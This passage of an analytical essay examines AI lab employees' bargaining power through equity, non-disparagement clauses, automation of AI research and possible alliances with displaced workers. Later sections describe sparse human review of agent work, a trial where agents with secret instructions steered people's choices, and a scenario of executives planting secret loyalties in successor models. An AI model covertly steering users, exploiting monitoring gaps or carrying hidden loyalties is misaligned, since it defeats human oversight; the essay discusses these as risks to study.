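However, a petition is unlikely to cause a 10% fall in the share price. At Anthropic's offer price, a fall of that size would erase about $140 billion in market value, many times the likely value of a military contract. Investors would probably need to fear something bigger, such as a long delay to the next model or the loss of the people who know how to build it. Employees' bargaining power comes from the same kind of threat, so the protests most likely to move the company's leaders are also the ones most likely to reduce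 the employees' own wealth.

A protest that lowered the share price would cost every shareholder the same percentage, whether or not they joined it. Employees who are sure a protest will happen can't avoid the loss by staying out, so owning shares gives them little reason not to join. Share ownership is more likely to stop a protest from starting, because colleagues who don't share the organisers' concerns have a financial reason to oppose them.

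Unvested shares are a more personal tie, because only the employee who resigns loses them. Suppose $4 million of the employee's $10 million has not yet vested. Resigning would cost the employee all $4 million, compared with $1 million from the fall in price. Most of Anthropic's employees are probably in this position, because they joined so recently that, on a standard four-year schedule, less than half of their first grant had vested by the time of the listing. Another lab may make up the loss for those willing to join it.

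Equity can also make an employee less dependent on the company. Suppose the employee's $10 million has fully vested, the lock-up has ended, and the employee sells everything. After 40% tax, $6 million would remain, enough for a household to spend $200,000 a year for 30 years even with no investment return. The employee no longer needs the salary and no longer loses money when the share price falls.

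This improves the employee's fallback in a way a job offer may not. Under the outside option principle, bargaining power depends on what a person can live on during a deadlock, and an employee with $6 million in the bank can hold out for years. At a private company, the controllers can limit this independence by delaying a tender offer or restricting who may sell. They lose most of that power when the company goes public and the lock-up ends.

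Anthropic's employees may be least willing to challenge the company in the months just after its listing, when they can see their shares change in value daily but many may be unable to sell. By the summer of 2027, the longest-serving employees could be among the most independent workers in the world, though recent recruits would still be waiting for most of their shares to vest.

A rich employee who is unhappy may find it easier to retire than to organise colleagues. Savings make a collective threat more credible only if the employees who have them also agree on what to demand.

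### Workers who are also part-owners

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright coined the term "contradictory class location" in the 1970s for people whose position gives them some interests of owners and some of workers. His main example was managers, who direct other people's work, as owners do, but also work for a salary and can be dismissed. Wright thought their interests pulled them in both directions, so they might side with either class in a conflict. He didn't regard them as a separate class with interests of their own.

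Lab employees fit this description better in some ways than in others. Wright originally defined class by control over investment, the equipment people work with, and other people's labour. Shares that can't change the result of a vote add nothing to an employee's control. By this test, an engineer with $10 million in stock is a very well-paid worker, and a research director who owns no shares is closer to being a capitalist than the engineer is.

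If class depends on where people's money comes from, the term fits the engineer much better. In an ordinary year, the engineer's $10 million in shares may rise by 5%, or $500,000, which is as much as the engineer's annual salary. A decision that lowers wages across the company but raises its profits could therefore leave the engineer better off.

Many other workers own shares, usually through a pension fund, but a typical fund invests in hundreds of companies, so a strike at one hardly affects it. A lab employee may have most of their family's wealth in the company that the strike would hurt. The conflict of interest therefore depends on how concentrated the holding is. An employee who sells the shares and buys a broad index fund is still rich but has much less reason to protect the employer.

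Low union membership in the technology industry is consistent with the idea that equity weakens workers' solidarity. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that only 3.7% of Americans in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with 10% of workers in other industries. Steinhorn partly attributes this to high pay and stock options, a practice that goes back to Hewlett-Packard's incentive schemes of the late 1930s. But people with scarce skills can often get good terms on their own, so they might not have joined unions even if their employers had paid them entirely in cash.

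Google's employees also receive shares, yet thousands of them opposed Project Maven in 2018. But they could sell their shares easily, and one drone contract was unlikely to have much effect on Alphabet's share price. OpenAI's employees had far more to lose in 2023, and their demand would protect the value of their shares. Neither case shows what employees would do if a demand they believed in threatened most of their wealth.

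Wright's term is therefore a fair description of many lab employees, especially those with large holdings they haven't been able to sell. It gives a reason to expect them to be divided, among themselves and in their own minds, but it doesn't show which side they will take.

### Contracts that limit criticism

Employees can also put pressure on a company by telling the public what they know. A non-disparagement clause takes this option away by forbidding current or former employees to criticise the company. It matters most after someone resigns, because the company can no longer fire them for speaking out.

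In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned. Someone with $10 million in vested shares could have lost all of it, compared with $1 million from a 10% fall in the share price.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign the agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would do the same. Those who signed the agreement couldn't mention it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were quiet because they were satisfied or because they had signed.

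The day after Piper's report, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, and that he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision. Piper then published company documents from 2023 that bore his signature and gave OpenAI broad power over former employees' equity. Within a week of the original report, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from the promise unless the promise was mutual.

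OpenAI said it had never carried out the threat, but the threat alone could still keep people quiet. The company gave way quickly once the public knew about it. Employees and potential recruits had reason to be angry, since any of them might one day want to leave, and OpenAI gave up very little by dropping the clause. Employees can win a concession like that much more easily than they can make a company turn down a government contract.

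Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms. Co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in July 2024 that they had been standard in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them that June.

More than two years later, Google DeepMind still had a clause of this kind. When Liguori resigned in October 2026, she made public an employment contract that forbids researchers to express negative opinions about the company for the rest of their lives. She told Steinhorn that "criticism is not disparagement." After some research, she concluded that no other frontier lab had a clause this restrictive.

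DeepMind is not reported to have threatened anyone's vested shares, so the clause seems less coercive than OpenAI's was. But it covered employees from the day they were hired, whereas OpenAI asked employees for their promise when they left. Under British law, an employer can't use a contract to stop workers from making certain disclosures in the public interest, such as reporting a crime or a danger to health and safety. But a researcher who merely thinks the company's military work is wrong may have no such protection.

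DeepMind is now looking to amend existing contracts retroactively, according to Steinhorn, who spoke to Liguori and current employees but does not quote the company. If it does, former employees could also benefit, depending on how far back the change applies. Employees also told Steinhorn that the bad publicity may have made management more cautious in dealing with the union campaign at the London office.

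That campaign could give employees a safer way to speak. The two current employees who talked to Steinhorn stayed anonymous, but a recognised union could negotiate openly on behalf of all 1,200 people in the office. On 1 December, employees were still waiting for the election that would decide whether the union could do so. The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, including technology that lets armed forces automate killing. DeepMind's lawyers argue that a union may negotiate only over matters such as holiday pay and working hours. The company seems much more willing to let researchers criticise its contracts than to let them refuse the work.

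## How automating AI research changes their bargaining power

The union organisers at Google DeepMind want a right to refuse work, and that right is worth most while the company needs people to do the work. AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, already do much of it. Apollo Research uses the word "handoff" for the process by which labs pass AI research from people to agents, and Pistillo and colleagues divide it into three parts:

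- **Execution** is doing the work, such as writing code and preparing training data.
- **Review** is checking what agents produce and watching them for harmful behaviour.
- **Decision-making** is choosing which questions to study and approving steps that are costly or hard to undo, such as releasing a model.

All three affect bargaining power. A researcher who no longer writes any code can still hold up a release by declining to approve it.

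### How far the handoff has gone

Nearly all the public evidence comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic published its measurements in September 2026. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) the same month and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) in November. The main outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic gave it access to internal data.

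| What is counted | Result | Who measured it, and how | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of the code Anthropic adopts | Over 90% in November 2026 | Anthropic, by authorship of the code | Whether the code was important |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude leads | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, using ratings from its own models | How much each task contributed to progress |
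| Agent workdays per human workday in OpenAI's research organisation | 3.1 in mid-August 2026, 5.7 in November | OpenAI, by agents' running time in eight-hour days | Whether the agents achieved anything |
| Speed at which Anthropic's models improve on well-specified tasks | About twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 | METR, from internal data | Progress on tasks that are hard to score |

In the 26% of work that Claude "leads", it does most of each task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves, so that person could have withheld approval. Anthropic uses a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. One level below "leads", Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. More than 90% of the work is at that level or above, but Anthropic found no category in which Claude was fully autonomous.

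OpenAI's ratio is also easy to misread because it counts an agent that runs day and night as three workdays. A ratio of 5.7 is therefore equivalent to about two agents running continuously for each researcher. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea raises the ratio as much as one that makes a discovery.

Agents also remain much better at some tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, working without help, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

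METR's estimate is the only one in the table from outside the companies. Readers can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

People now read very little of what agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work each week as possibly harmful, and people read about 50 of them, according to figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. The monitors flag only one or two records in every thousand, so people read roughly one record in a million, or fewer, through this process. At OpenAI, the equivalent is between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 coding sessions. These figures cover safety monitoring but not the ordinary checks that researchers make on results they plan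 to use, about which the labs have published much less. OpenAI did find that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

Decision-making is the part of AI research that labs have handed over least. High-level planning makes up a very small share of what OpenAI's agents write, and people there still decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Across the labs, people such as chief executives, chief scientists and members of safety committees make the final decision on releases. But agents are taking over smaller decisions. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and a person's only meaningful role was to set the direction.

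A person's formal approval may also mean less than it seems. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose an option 86% of the time when the AI agents helping them had secret instructions to favour it.

### Why their power may grow before it shrinks

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours from idea to result. People spend 80 of those hours writing code, preparing data and watching over experiments, and the other 20 choosing what to test, interpreting the results and deciding what to do next. If agents can do the first part ten times faster but can't do the second part at all, the 80 hours shrink to 8. The project then takes 28 hours, and people still do the work in 20 of them.

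The lab can now finish about 3.6 projects in the time one used to take, so if its researchers stop work for 280 hours, it loses ten projects instead of fewer than three. If the number of staff stays the same, each person's absence also loses the lab about 3.6 times as much research.

Each researcher also directs more of the company's resources. By August 2026, one in ten of OpenAI's researchers was using more than $7,000 of computing a day to run agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Over 250 working days, that would come to $1.75 million, more than OpenAI's average stock-based pay per employee in 2025. According to Udinmwen, the highest daily bills have since reached $23,000. If the person directing those agents stops working, much of that capacity can't be put to good use until someone else takes over.

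Making the agents faster would not help the lab much, because the project would still take 20 hours if they did their part instantly. The part of a process that doesn't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Thomas Kwa of METR uses similar reasoning to argue that work other than coding limits what Anthropic can gain from faster coding, although others at METR disagree.

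Nash's formula gives a similar result. In the earlier example, the company and its employees produced 100 together, with fallbacks of 20 and 30, and the employees received 55. Suppose faster research doubles the joint value to 200, but the company's fallback stays at 20 because agents can make little progress without people. With their own fallback still at 30, the employees would receive 105. The company would lose 75 if they refused, compared with 25 before.

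But the company also has a stronger reason to automate the remaining human work. Before agents took over everything else, making the human part ten times faster would have cut the project from 100 hours to 82, less than a fifth. Afterward, the same improvement cuts it from 28 hours to 10, nearly two-thirds. Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to increase this pressure, because a lab that keeps people in the process could fall behind one that doesn't. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond.

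It therefore becomes more expensive for the company both to lose employees and to keep them. This is one reason for employees to make demands early, before the company has automated the work they still do.

The example is too simple in ways that probably exaggerate employees' power. A researcher can think about one project while agents work on another, and a growing number of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once, so one session can wait for a person while the rest of the lab keeps working. Some steps also depend on chips, and an experiment that needs a week on the available computers will take a week however quickly someone wrote the code. If computing power limits the pace of research, a refusal by employees delays it less.

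Not all employees would gain bargaining power. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers turned to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This shift has probably weakened engineers whose power came from being the only person who could fix something, and strengthened the people who choose experiments and judge results.

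A smaller group of indispensable people might find it easier to act together, as Turner hoped at Google. But a company can also afford very large retention bonuses for ten people, which it couldn't for a thousand.

### The bargain once agents can carry on alone

Suppose that agents later learn to do most of the remaining work. If the staff refuse to cooperate, the company can still produce 65 of the original 100 without them. The employees' fallback drops to 5, because rival labs have automated the same jobs and have little reason to hire. Agreement now adds only 30, which the two sides split equally:

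**employees' share = 5 + ½ (100 − 5 − 65) = 20**

The company receives 80, so a refusal would leave it 15 worse off. The employees' share is 35 points lower than in the first example, and 22.5 of those points come from the company's better fallback. Even if rivals kept hiring as eagerly as before and the employees' fallback stayed at 30, the employees would receive only 32.5.

The outside option principle doesn't help employees here. Under this principle, the split depends on what supports each side during a dispute, and a lab whose agents keep working has an income throughout, so the company's 65 counts in full. Rich employees could live on their savings for years, but the company could hold out too.

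Employees would have to give up a much larger share of their pay to change the company's conduct. When they received 55, they could make up for a cancelled military contract worth 5 to the company by giving up about a tenth of their pay. If they received 20, making up for the same contract would take a quarter of their pay. If government threats raised the company's cost of refusing the contract to 30, employees couldn't cover it even by working for nothing.

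Employees' pay might still rise in absolute terms. If automation made the joint value ten times as large and the fallbacks grew in proportion, a 20% share would be worth 200, compared with 55 originally. Larger pay packages in the next few years would therefore not show that employees had kept their bargaining power, since pay could rise even as the company needed them less.

The shift could happen quickly, because agents don't have to match people's judgement before a lab can manage without it. Suppose the project takes 28 hours with people in charge, and agents can do the last 20 hours of it in 2, but choose so badly that half of all projects are useless. The lab would finish a project every 10 hours and get a useful result every 20, which is still faster than with people in charge, even if the people never choose badly. The lab would have to run two projects for each useful result, so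 good human judgement would keep its value for longer where chips are scarce. It would also keep its value for decisions where one mistake could be disastrous.

### How soon companies and researchers expect this

Pistillo and colleagues write that labs expect to finish handing off AI research, with no person left in the loop, between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI has published a more modest goal of building, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. It also acknowledges that it doesn't yet know how to get safely all the way to self-improving AI. Under OpenAI's plan, some people would still have the power to refuse in 2028, though perhaps not many.

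Companies have a reason to make bold predictions, since these attract investment. But OpenAI reports that by September 2026 it had met its previous target, an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Other labs give vaguer timelines. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind predicted in 2025 that an automated researcher was "a few years away" (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI system that designs its own successor does not yet exist and is not inevitable, but could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

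Anthropic's position has since changed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic had announced by November that it might soon meet its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". It based this on expectations for future models rather than observations of current ones.

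Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at frontier labs, four had previously worked at one, and most of the others were academics. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Seventeen participants predicted a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then take over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally run whole research cycles. One professor thought that people would become the bottleneck at the last stage, and that companies would "try to remove the humans, by all means". Another participant gave a financial reason for replacing people, estimating that $100,000 of computing might do the work of researchers who cost $1 million. The participants'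 predictions diverged beyond that stage, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the labs.

The sample is small and probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. The study invited 182 researchers, some found by searching for papers on self-improving AI and others through personal contacts. The interviews took place before the rapid changes of 2026, so the participants might give earlier dates now.

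Still, the study suggests that if employees lose their bargaining power, it won't be because they didn't see it coming. At least some of the seven lab researchers must have been working for companies that were trying to do something the researchers considered gravely dangerous. Many more employees expressed a similar concern when they signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026, and they didn't threaten to stop work either.

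### Fewer people who can see what is happening

Employees can also restrain a lab without bargaining, because they see what it does and can object to it or report it. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's directors relied on evidence against Altman from Sutskever and Murati. A lab that ran mostly on AI agents would employ fewer people who could supply such evidence.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes the most extreme version of this danger. Advanced AI could allow a leader to replace soldiers, officials and workers with systems loyal to one person. A lab's chief executive who had replaced the staff could order the AI workforce to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models without anyone else knowing. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, until armies were using systems that would obey the executive. A lab could also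 develop new weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle.

In one of the report's scenarios, a lab builds an AI system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want stricter ethical limits, but managers successfully argue that these would reduce productivity. The system will therefore carry out unethical instructions as long as they are legal, possibly including an instruction to insert secret loyalties. The engineers lose their influence over the lab's future when they lose this argument, while they are still employed there.

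Forethought's coup scenario is unlikely and assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2025. Automating research would also remove witnesses to ordinary misconduct and mistakes. To tamper with a major model today, an executive would have to deceive or recruit many of the people who build and test it, and any of them could go to a journalist or regulator. If three executives ran the same process with AI agents, a government or criminal group would have only three people to bribe or threaten. Even three well-intentioned executives could talk themselves into a reckless plan that a larger team would have questioned.

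Boards, auditors and regulators would also be worse off, because they rely on employees to tell them what is happening inside the company. An automated incident report might be accurate, but executives would decide what went into it.

Employees can keep their jobs and still lose the ability to spot and report problems, because they can't report a hidden flaw in code that no person has read. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers who leave the hands-on work to agents may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. According to Pistillo and colleagues, one lab has already acknowledged that its teams may accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

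Outsiders may also see less of the technology. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them, and some may never be released. A company could then gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected labs to reserve models that can do AI research for internal use, and a fifth expected labs to release them publicly. Some participants thought insiders would leak the news, but leaks would become less likely as the number of insiders fell.

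Automation could make some work easier to inspect. Agents leave extensive records, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not tolerate. Chan and colleagues also expect better oversight tools, which might allow a small team to check far more than a large one can now. But the people who control the company decide who may read the records. The public would benefit only if some readers were willing to defy those in control and could keep their jobs, or at least their freedom to speak, afterward.

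### Reasons employees might keep some power

Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold while Claude was taking on more and more of the work, which counts against the idea that automation empties a lab. If agents let each researcher achieve more, a company has a reason to hire more researchers. That reason lasts only as long as agents need people to direct them, but that could be years if the agents' research judgement improves slowly.

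Employees could lose bargaining power even as the payroll grows, because a company can employ thousands of people in sales and support whose absence would not delay a model. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking the number of researchers alongside other measures, including how researchers spend their time and how often the company uses AI in high-stakes decisions. The most useful measure of bargaining power would be the number of people who could stop a release by refusing to work.

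Labs might also keep people for their judgement. Agents still fail at many hard tasks, and OpenAI maintains that humans are "still central" to AI development. If agents never learn to choose good experiments, people will always have to do the last 20 hours of the project, and those people will stay powerful. But the senior researchers and executives who set the direction would probably be the last to be replaced, and they are closer to the controllers than anyone else on the staff. Their continued power would do little to help a junior engineer who objected to one of their decisions.

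Legal responsibility could protect a different group. If a law required a named person to approve each release, that person would have a veto even if agents were better at every part of the research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic is considering whether to require human approval for certain decisions as agents take on more work, but it has not said which ones. But under such a law, the company would normally choose who approves releases. Unless the law also protected a safety officer from dismissal, the company could replace one who refused to sign much more easily than it could have replaced several hundred researchers in 2023.

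Finally, AI systems might refuse illegitimate orders. Forethought doesn't expect them to obey leaders unconditionally by default, because companies will be under pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms. It recommends that developers train research systems to refuse to help anyone get around security or insert secret loyalties. This could work better than relying on employees in one respect, since executives can offer employees retention bonuses to gain their cooperation but couldn't do the same with AI systems.

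But the executives whom these refusals are supposed to restrain also control how the lab trains its systems. They could remove the rule from every copy of the next version with one change, whereas they would have to persuade or replace human staff individually. Forethought therefore also calls for outside groups to test the models, and for security measures that hold even against senior executives. Labs can't yet guarantee that a model will do what its developers intend, so a rule might also fail even if no one tampered with it.

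Even an AI system that reliably refused illegal orders would refuse only some of the work employees have objected to. Turner and Liguori resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which allows any lawful use, and training a system to refuse illegal orders would not make it refuse those uses.

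## Whether they would side with displaced workers

Lab employees have resigned over military contracts and signed letters about the pace of AI research. They could also use their bargaining power to help displaced workers, who have little of their own. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80,000 Hours, 2026), Sun, a journalist who interviews lab researchers off the record, says that most of the American factories automated in the twentieth century had unions, so owners had to negotiate over the new machines. She argues that most white-collar workers today have no organisation that could negotiate for them.

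### What would count as an alliance

An engineer's sympathy for a laid-off copywriter doesn't change what the company does. An alliance between lab employees and displaced workers needs three things. The two groups must want the same thing from a company or government, such as a levy on AI revenue to pay for retraining. Lab employees must make some sacrifice for displaced workers, such as accepting a lower share price or risking their jobs. And an organisation must join the two groups, so that displaced workers help decide what to demand and when to settle.

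Suppose a lab is about to launch a product that does the work of insurance claims handlers, and several hundred of the lab's engineers belong to a union that also represents claims handlers. The two groups would be allied if the union demanded two years' pay for anyone who lost a job to the product and the engineers refused to finish it until the lab agreed. But if the engineers made the same demand without consulting any claims handlers, they could settle for six months' pay and the claims handlers would have no way to object.

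In Britain, a union can lawfully call a strike only over a dispute between workers and their own employer, and the dispute must be mainly about their own employment. So DeepMind's London staff probably could not lawfully strike over layoffs at an insurance company.

### How many people AI has displaced so far

In early 2026, several technology companies announced large layoffs and cited productivity gains from AI. Meta planned to cut more than 15,000 people, about 20% of its workforce. Block cut about 4,000, or 40%, and Atlassian about 1,600, or 10%. Amazon announced 16,000 cuts on top of earlier ones. These figures, from the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70*, add up to almost seven times Anthropic's staff. The newsletter calls the trend "contested". A company that hired too many people has a reason to credit AI for the layoffs instead of admitting its mistake.

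The effect on the whole economy is much less clear. US unemployment was only 4.1% in July 2026, although the workforce was shrinking, according to Fortune (2026). People who have stopped looking for work don't count as unemployed, so the rate may understate the problem. In June, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five a net loss and three a net gain, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026).

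Layoff counts also leave out people whom employers never hired. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and gets no interviews may never learn whether AI was the reason. Such people are hard to count and even harder to organise, because they share no former workplace and may not know that they were displaced.

### Reasons to expect an alliance

Other technology companies are cutting some jobs that resemble those of lab employees. An OpenAI engineer may well know people laid off by Block or Amazon. Meta trains advanced AI models and is also making some of the largest cuts, so some of its staff may be automating their colleagues' work. According to Steinhorn, layoffs, job insecurity and closer surveillance have made employees at Meta, Google and Microsoft more interested in forming unions.

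Much of that interest probably comes from fear for their own jobs, and many researchers at the labs don't yet feel that fear. DeepMind, for example, has had no layoffs in years. Engineers also resemble only some displaced workers, and have less in common with bookkeepers or call-centre agents.

Lab employees might also support displaced workers because they expect to lose their own jobs. People who think they may soon need unemployment insurance have a selfish reason to make it generous. DeepMind's union supporters told Steinhorn that researchers should organise now, before companies claim that automation can replace them too.

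But an engineer with $6 million in the bank and a claims handler with two months' savings could lose their jobs in the same week and need quite different things. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told Canadian parliamentarians that he had asked engineers at an AI company what they would do once they succeeded and no longer had jobs. Some expected to click "accept suggestion" all day, and others to take "a much-needed vacation", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Duvenaud concluded that nobody had really thought it through, but perhaps some of them had, and knew they could afford the vacation.

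Many lab employees seem worried about other people's jobs. Sun asked researchers what advice they would give a 17-year-old with average grades. Almost all had no idea, and they expected few jobs to be left for such people. Sun found that most people in the industry, whatever their politics, expected mass job losses within a few years. Sun chose the interviewees, some of whom were friends, so they may not be typical. Nobody seems to have published a survey of what lab employees want for displaced workers.

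Worry about job losses can also make people look after themselves. Some of Sun's interviewees keep building AI because they expect it to cure diseases and make everyone richer, or because they think someone else would build it anyway. Others want to secure a stake for themselves and their families to avoid ending up in a "permanent underclass". Someone with that fear could campaign for a better safety net, but holding on to as many shares as possible is easier because it doesn't require anyone else to cooperate.

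### Reasons to doubt it

Reis notes that researchers have often regarded AI workers as "incompatible with labour activism", because they are skilled, can easily change jobs and have a lot of freedom at work. Their wealth is another obstacle to an alliance with displaced workers, but it doesn't rule one out.

Anthropic's revenue over the twelve months to September 2026 was about $35 billion. A 1% levy would have raised $350 million, enough to pay 35,000 displaced workers $10,000 each. If the levy caused a 2% fall in the share price, an employee with $10 million in stock would lose $200,000, which is more than most people earn in a year, but would still have $9.8 million. An employee that wealthy doesn't need the safety net the levy would fund, and so would have to support it for other people's sake.

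Past protests suggest that well-paid employees will sometimes act on behalf of people they don't know. Reis cites a letter in which Google and Amazon workers, out of concern for Palestinians, pressed their employers to cancel a cloud contract with Israel. But one such contract is a small part of either company's business, while an AI lab's value depends heavily on selling AI that does work people are now paid to do. A demand that made replacing workers slower or more expensive could therefore reduce employees' wealth far more than losing one contract would.

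Social distance may matter as much as money. Leicht argues that redistribution lasts because most people work, face similar risks and can imagine themselves in one another's place, so welfare feels like shared insurance. Once a small group has escaped those risks, its members may still feel compassion for everyone else but start to wonder why they should keep paying. Leicht is describing a fully automated economy, but some lab employees have already escaped most of the risks that other workers face. Sun points out that most people outside the industry don't know anyone who works at a lab.

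Some influential people in AI are indifferent to what happens to humans, or would prefer AI systems to be in charge. One told Sun that he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the labs.

Lab employees have also helped cause the displacement. This might make them feel responsible and more willing to help than a bystander would be, but displaced workers may not want their help. *Do AI Androids Dream of Electric Layoffs?*, from the labour magazine In These Times, calls the AI industry "already a disaster for workers". A copywriter who lost a job to Claude might reasonably object to serving on a committee with the engineers who trained it.

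### Whether they could agree on a demand

According to Sun, many AI researchers in San Francisco are excited about universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The public is less keen, according to a global survey described in TIME's *People Want Jobs, Not UBI* (2026). Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic adviser, reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans would rather have a jobs guarantee than a basic income if AI caused job losses. If lab employees campaigned for basic income on behalf of displaced workers, they might be asking for something many of those workers don't want.

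Lab employees and displaced workers might find it easier to agree on sharing AI companies' profits. In polling that Ramamurti describes, a plurality of Americans thought every citizen should own an equal share of robots and AI systems, and an even larger percentage wanted AI companies to share their profits with the public. Trump voters were only somewhat more likely than Democratic voters to favour private ownership. The profits could pay for either a basic income or a jobs guarantee, so the two groups could agree to share them before deciding how to spend them. Lab employees would bear part of the cost through their stock in the companies.

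There is better evidence about the politics of technology founders than about those of lab employees. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed hundreds of technology entrepreneurs for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019). Most supported redistribution through taxes and public spending, which is unusual among rich Americans. But they opposed much government regulation of business, including rules that protect workers, and were wary of unions. If lab employees think the same way, they might support a generous basic income but oppose any rule that gave displaced workers a say in how companies use AI.

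But founders and employees have different interests. A law against unfair dismissal restricts founders, who hire and dismiss people, but protects engineers. Founders may also dislike regulation more than employees do. But many lab employees are now as rich as successful founders. Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra attributed entrepreneurs' views partly to shared general attitudes, not just to financial interests, and lab employees may have some of the same attitudes. The study predates the current AI boom, so it isn't conclusive evidence of what either group thinks about mass job losses.

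### Political donations

Lab employees' political donations have mostly gone to supporters of AI safety laws. By the end of March 2026, Anthropic employees had made 302 donations to political campaigns, worth more than $880,000, and OpenAI employees had made 162, worth more than $300,000, according to *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*, an analysis by the AI policy publication Transformer. Anthropic employees gave the most to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53. Both laws deal mainly with the safety of advanced AI.

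These donors were a small minority. The Anthropic total averages more than $12,500 per donor, so about 70 people gave it. A more recent count on Transformer's election site puts Anthropic employees' political donations at $5.29 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei, who is a controller. He and five others gave at least $3.9 million of that. The donations are therefore weak evidence of what the company's other 5,300 or so employees want.

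Many more employees have given to AnthroPAC, a political committee that Anthropic set up in April 2026. It takes voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and plans to support candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Transformer later counted about $360,000 in contributions. Employees of OpenAI, Google and DeepMind have also given to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's official website.

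One Anthropic employee gave $100,000 to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which, despite its name, belongs to the same AI safety network as Public First. Donors may still have liked their chosen candidates' economic policies, and someone can care about both safety and jobs. But these records show no sign of an organised effort by lab employees to elect people who would help displaced workers.

### Gifts of shares

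Lab employees' charitable pledges are far larger than their political donations. About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme that matches the shares they pledge to charity. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each pledged by newer employees. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, cites an estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock, to which the company would add roughly $53 billion. If half of 5,300 employees pledged the $23 billion, they pledged almost $9 million each on average, though a few early employees probably account for much of the total.

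Pledges this large suggest that rich employees care about more than getting richer, but they don't suggest much interest in displaced workers. Nonprofits hope the money will go to causes ranging from global health to animal welfare, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Large funders with ties to the company also support AI safety. Nobody has published a breakdown of the causes employees intend their shares to support.

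Even very generous AI employees might, on principle, give little to the workers their products displace. Many donors in this community are influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. The same $10,000 might support a laid-off American copywriter for two or three months or protect thousands of children in poor countries from malaria, and a donor who compares the two will usually choose the children.

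Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on the labour market. It has also pledged $150 million to a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits and trains them to use AI. Together, these sums are about what the company spent on computing and infrastructure in an average week in the first half of 2026. There is no public evidence that employees bargained for either commitment.

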